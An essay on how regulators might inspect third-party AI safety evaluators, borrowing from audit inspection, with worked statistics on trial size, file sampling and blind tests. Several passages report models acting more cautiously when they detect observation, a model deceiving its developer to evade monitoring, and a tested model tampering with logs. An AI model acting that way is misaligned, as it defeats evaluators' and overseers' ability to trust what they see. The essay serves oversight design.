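Suppose an evaluator tested whether a new model helps novices plan a dangerous laboratory procedure. The evaluator gave 20 people the model and the internet, and gave another 20 only the internet. Experts then graded their plans. Six people with the model produced a workable plan, compared with four without it. The evaluator's test plan had defined significant help as a rise of at least 15 percentage points in the share of people who produced a workable plan. The observed rise was 10 points and was not statistically significant, so the evaluator reported that the model gave novices no significant help, and the developer released it.

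An inspector would ask: was the evidence sufficient for this conclusion when it was issued? To answer, the inspector would read:

- the test plan and its edit history, to see whether anyone moved the 15-point line after the results came in
- the log of the model version, and any evidence that the released version was the same
- the settings, including whether the safeguards were on and how much practice participants had with the model
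- transcripts of failed attempts, to see whether the model lacked the ability or merely refused in a way that a persistent user could get around
- the graders' marks, and whether graders knew who had used the model
- the list of anyone the team excluded, with reasons
- drafts of the conclusion and any objections from colleagues

The trial was so small that its size alone would justify a serious finding. With 20 people in each group, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of 17 points to a rise of about 35, more than twice the evaluator's own threshold of 15. The evaluator failed to detect significant help from the model but reported that there was none. If one novice in five succeeds unaided and the model makes no difference, the evaluator would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 15-point rise with 95% confidence.

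This would correspond to a Part I.A deficiency. The evaluator could have avoided it, without recruiting more participants, by writing that it had found no clear sign of help but that the trial was too small to rule help out. The deficiency finding would stand even if a larger trial later showed that the model was harmless, just as the audit of the gym chain stayed deficient after the gyms grew by 3% a year.

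Now suppose the trial had 100 people in each group, and 21 succeeded with the model and 20 without. That result rules out a rise in the success rate of more than about 10 percentage points. But the recruitment list shows that the model group originally had 104 people, and the file has no record of what happened to the other four. Even if all four had succeeded, the trial would still rule out a rise of more than about 14 points. The conclusion has enough support despite the inadequate record, so this would be a lesser finding, like those in Part I.B.

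Both findings depend on arithmetic and the evaluator's own threshold, so inspectors should be able to agree on them. They would find it harder to agree on whether the team tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities. An inspector of the gym chain's audit could compare the managers' growth rate with outside forecasts. The nearest comparison for an AI evaluator is what other teams were doing with similar models in the same month, which those teams may not have published.

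Inspectors would need a dated list of known methods so that they could compare each evaluation with what was known when it was done. If a researcher publishes a much better way of prompting models in May, an evaluation from March is not deficient for lacking it. Without the dates, inspectors would judge old work with new knowledge, which is the hindsight that process review is supposed to avoid.

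Inspectors of AI evaluators would also need to work faster than audit inspectors do. On the PCAOB's timetable, a developer might have replaced the model several times before the report came out. Fixing a faulty quality control system could still wait a year, since the same evaluator will test the next model. But if a conclusion about a model that people are using is unsupported, the evaluator should have only weeks to withdraw it, qualify it or do the missing work.

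### Fourteen clean files

Suppose inspectors choose files at random from an evaluator with a large number of them, and every file they read is sound. The chance of this result is:

chance that all the files are sound = (1 − share of deficient files)^(number of files read)

If one file in five is deficient, 13 files chosen at random will all be sound 5.5% of the time, and 14 will all be sound 4.4% of the time. Inspectors therefore need to check 14 files and find them all sound to be 95% sure that fewer than one in five is deficient.

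| What inspectors want to be 95% sure of | Files they must read |
|---|---|
| Fewer than one in five deficient, with none found | 14 |
| Fewer than one in five deficient, with one found | 22 |
| Fewer than one in five deficient, with none found by inspectors who overlook a fifth of deficient files | 18 |
| Fewer than one in ten deficient, with none found | 29 |
| Fewer than one in twenty deficient, with none found | 59 |

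Allowing one file in five to be deficient is generous for work that informs decisions about catastrophic risks. But an AI evaluator may not have 59 files, or even 14. At an evaluator that completes ten evaluations a year, inspectors would have to read eight to be 95% sure that fewer than two were deficient. At one that completes 20, they would have to read ten to rule out four or more with the same confidence. They could combine several years, but the staff and methods might have changed so much that the old files would be weak evidence of the quality of the new ones.

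Reading every file would be simpler at small evaluators. Evaluators also couldn't gain by predicting which file inspectors will choose, as audit partners often can. Inspectors could still keep their focus areas secret, so that a team couldn't perfect its scoring records and neglect its notes on excluded runs. But reading every file would burden the evaluator. A team with three weeks before a model's release can't easily add hours. In the earlier model of an audit team with a fixed budget, inspection moved time from judgement to paperwork.

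### Finding inspectors and getting them in

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise to match each role in the development team. If that is right, a team inspecting the evaluators would need much of the same expertise. Most people who have it work for developers or evaluators.

Independence rules would shrink this small pool. AB 1405 bars an auditor from assigning anyone to an audit who, as an employee of the client, had a material role in its subject during the previous 12 months. A similar rule for inspectors would exclude many of the people who know current methods. Evaluators could review each other instead, but peer reviews of American audit firms apparently failed to distinguish good auditors from bad ones. AI evaluators are also fewer than accounting firms were, and have closer ties to one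 another.

Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that having evaluators work inside the company they assess was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Inspectors who visited for a few weeks would have less time to make friends there, and their job would include looking for signs that an embedded team had softened its conclusions.

Chiodo also thinks auditors primarily need access to people, because a team with a million documents is as helpless as a team with none. This objection applies to any review based on records. Inspectors could use interviews to find their way through the file and still base their findings on written evidence, as the PCAOB does. They should also interview staff who disagreed with the conclusion, since drafts don't always record who objected or why.

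An inspector of AI evaluators would need the developer's permission as well as the evaluator's, because much of the evaluator's file is confidential to the developer. A law could override the confidentiality agreements, but inspectors would still need security checks and a safe place to read, because some of the material is dangerous. Without such a law, the developer could decide how thoroughly inspectors examine its own evaluator's work.

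Secrecy also makes publication harder. The PCAOB's "Issuer A" stays anonymous because there are thousands of listed companies, but only six companies have signed the White House's AI accord, so readers would soon work out which one "Developer A" was. An inspector could publish the grade and the type of fault, such as a trial too small to support its conclusion, and keep the task and model confidential. Developers, like evaluators, would probably want a right of reply, and they should have one on matters of secrecy. They should have no say over the inspector's verdict on their evaluator, just as a company's managers have none over the PCAOB's verdict on their auditor.

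The most severe sanctions might be hard to use. According to GovBuddy, California must have procedures for suspending or ending a verification organisation's designation, and these must consider conflicts of interest, cybersecurity lapses and failure to keep adequate documentation. But if only five organisations can test for a particular danger, suspending one would remove a fifth of the capacity. Suspension would also leave METR free to continue any voluntary tests that are not covered audits. Penalties in Illinois reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), but the act's duties fall mainly on developers.

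### Evaluations have no restatements

AI evaluation has almost no equivalent of the restatements and share-price reactions that audit researchers use. Suppose evaluators issue 40 reassuring conclusions a year and four are wrong. If each wrong conclusion has a 2% chance of leading to visible harm that someone traces to the model, there would be one such case every 12 or 13 years on average. At that rate, a study of whether evaluators with good inspection grades made fewer mistakes would take generations.

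Incident reports will help a little. Illinois will require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. Under the engrossed bill, these incidents include some events short of a disaster, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Such events may happen more often than deaths or injuries. However, the bill provides only for anonymous, combined figures in the state's annual report, so outside researchers could not match an incident to the evaluation that missed it.

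If an evaluator overstates a model's danger, the error is even less likely to be discovered, because the developer may add safeguards or delay the release, and nobody learns what would have happened otherwise. An evaluator that fears inspectors might therefore prefer to exaggerate, much as banks' auditors accepted loan allowances that were cautious and less accurate. Inspectors could counter this by checking the evidence for alarming conclusions as well as reassuring ones.

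Without outcomes to check against, inspectors and evaluators could also agree on a method that doesn't work. Transluce reported in August 2026 that frontier models behave differently depending on who they think they are talking to. According to Krywko, the effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers when they thought the user worked at an AI company. The written reasoning of some older models showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models no longer reveal this. An evaluator could therefore keep a perfect transcript of behaviour that ordinary users would never see, and an inspector would find nothing wrong with the file.

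Chiodo proposes sampling the model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that sampling random interactions doesn't let evaluators anticipate new problems. An inspector could at least check whether the evaluator had tested for changes in behavior when the model detects observation, and had mentioned this effect in the conclusion.

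### Advantages of digital records

AI evaluators' files can be more complete than auditors' files, because a computer can save every prompt and answer with the time, whereas an audit file depends on what the team chose to write down. Inspectors can also search the evaluators' whole record. Suppose a file has 1,000 transcripts and graders misread 20 of them. An inspector who reads 14 at random has a 75% chance of seeing none of the errors. A second AI model could regrade all 1,000 and pass the disagreements to a person, much as PCAOB staff hope to use AI for first readings of audit files. The second model might make the same mistakes as the original graders, so people would still need to check some of the transcripts on which both agreed.

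Digital files can also make tampering easier to detect. A digital fingerprint is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and changing a single character of the file produces a different code. If an evaluator sent the regulator a fingerprint of each day's logs during the test, the regulator could detect whether the evaluator later rewrote them, as KPMG staff rewrote working papers before an inspection.

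A fingerprint doesn't show that the evaluator saved every run. To check that, inspectors could compare the evaluator's file with a record the evaluator doesn't control. Tests often run on the developer's servers, which may keep their own logs. If those logs show 1,200 runs and the evaluator's file contains 1,140, the evaluator would have to explain the missing 60. This check could miss omitted runs if the developer and evaluator colluded, or if the model under test had interfered with both records.

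Inspectors could repeat part of an AI evaluation, which is rarely possible with an audit of last year's accounts. They would need the same model version, tools and settings, and would have to allow for chance variation in the model's answers. Developers would therefore have to keep old versions available, perhaps for several years. Repeating the test with newer methods could serve almost the same purpose as a restatement of accounts. If the old model can now do something the evaluator had ruled out, the earlier conclusion was wrong, but the inspector would still have to read the file to judge whether the evaluator had been careless.

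### Blind samples with known answers

Medical laboratories also do work whose errors can go unnoticed, since a patient rarely learns that a test result was slightly wrong. American rules deal with this partly through proficiency testing, in which an outside programme typically sends a laboratory five samples three times a year and checks its results against the known answers. For most tests, the laboratory must get at least four of the five right. It normally knows these samples are a test, although it must treat them like any others. In a blind version, the samples look like ordinary patients' samples, so the laboratory can't take special care with them.

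A regulator could do the same with AI evaluators. It could have a developer train a model with a planted fault, such as a skill that appears only when the user asks in a particular way, and send it to an evaluator as an ordinary pre-release model. METR's staff already use codenames for unreleased models, which would make the disguise easier. Because the regulator would know about the fault, it could check whether the evaluator's conclusion was correct as well as whether the file supported it.

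Some of the models would need to have no planted faults, or an evaluator could pass by reporting a fault in every model. Suppose a good evaluator judges nine models in ten correctly and a poor one judges five in ten correctly.

| Test | Good evaluator passes | Poor evaluator passes |
|---|---|---|
| At least 4 right out of 5 | 92% | 19% |
| At least 8 right out of 10 | 93% | 5% |

Even five samples would distinguish these two evaluators far better than years of waiting for disasters. But an evaluator might spend weeks on a model, so five false models a year could take up much of its capacity. Testing smaller parts of the work would take less time. For example, regulators could slip transcripts with known scores into a batch that the evaluator's graders are marking. This would check the scoring but not whether the team could draw out a hidden ability.

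Keeping the test blind would be difficult. Few companies build frontier models, so an evaluator's staff might notice that no release was due or that the model resembled an existing one. The developer would have to know about the test and might warn an evaluator it liked. Some faults would be too dangerous to plant, so the regulator would have to give the model a harmless secret skill instead of a dangerous one.

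A good score on blind samples would mainly show that an evaluator can find the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant. A model that develops a fault during ordinary training may hide it differently. Blind samples could replace only some of the missing information about outcomes, and evaluators might start to specialise in planted faults unless the regulator changed those faults often.

### Who might oversee the evaluators

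Proposals for more outside checks on AI companies predate the current laws. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health and the environment, and concluded that audits are unlikely to make developers accountable without careful design of the institutions around them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for rigorous outside assessment of safety and security practices at leading AI companies, and propose levels of assurance ranging from a time-limited review to continuous checks designed to withstand deception.

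Levels like these would show readers how much work supported a conclusion, which a clean audit opinion doesn't. Someone would still have to check that an evaluator claiming a high level had done the work it requires. *Frontier AI Auditing* has contributors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so it draws on practical experience but also reflects the views of organisations that would do the auditing.

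Industry might run the oversight body. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe a plan for an American-led Frontier AI Standards Body, which Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, published in July 2026. He would model the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the brokerage industry funds and the SEC supervises. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal also modeled on FINRA.

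Such a body could probably hire experts faster than a government agency and pay them more, but it could repeat the weaknesses of the accountants' old peer reviews. Much would depend on whether developers could influence which files the new body opened and what it published. It would also need explicit authority over evaluators, because a body that only set standards for models would not inspect evaluators' files.

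State governments have taken smaller steps. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license AI auditors, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an overview by the Transparency Coalition, a campaign group. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that a group of experts in California was due to recommend in November whether to set standards for an adequate AI audit. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators, so part of the field seems willing to accept some rules.

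The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. For example, a company might use a narrow but well-documented evaluation as a defence in court. SB 813 limits this risk by making an audit relevant but not conclusive in a lawsuit over harm. It also doesn't require developers to hire an auditor.

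Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, wants independent quality reviews of the assessors themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the White House accord calls for independent assessments but doesn't define who may carry them out or what independence requires, so two developers could keep the same promise with very different amounts of scrutiny. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from rules that favoured accredited firms, but she is right that the accord leaves these terms undefined.

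The six companies that signed the accord (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to adopt minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The companies may therefore hire their auditors a month before settling the standards for the controls those auditors will examine.
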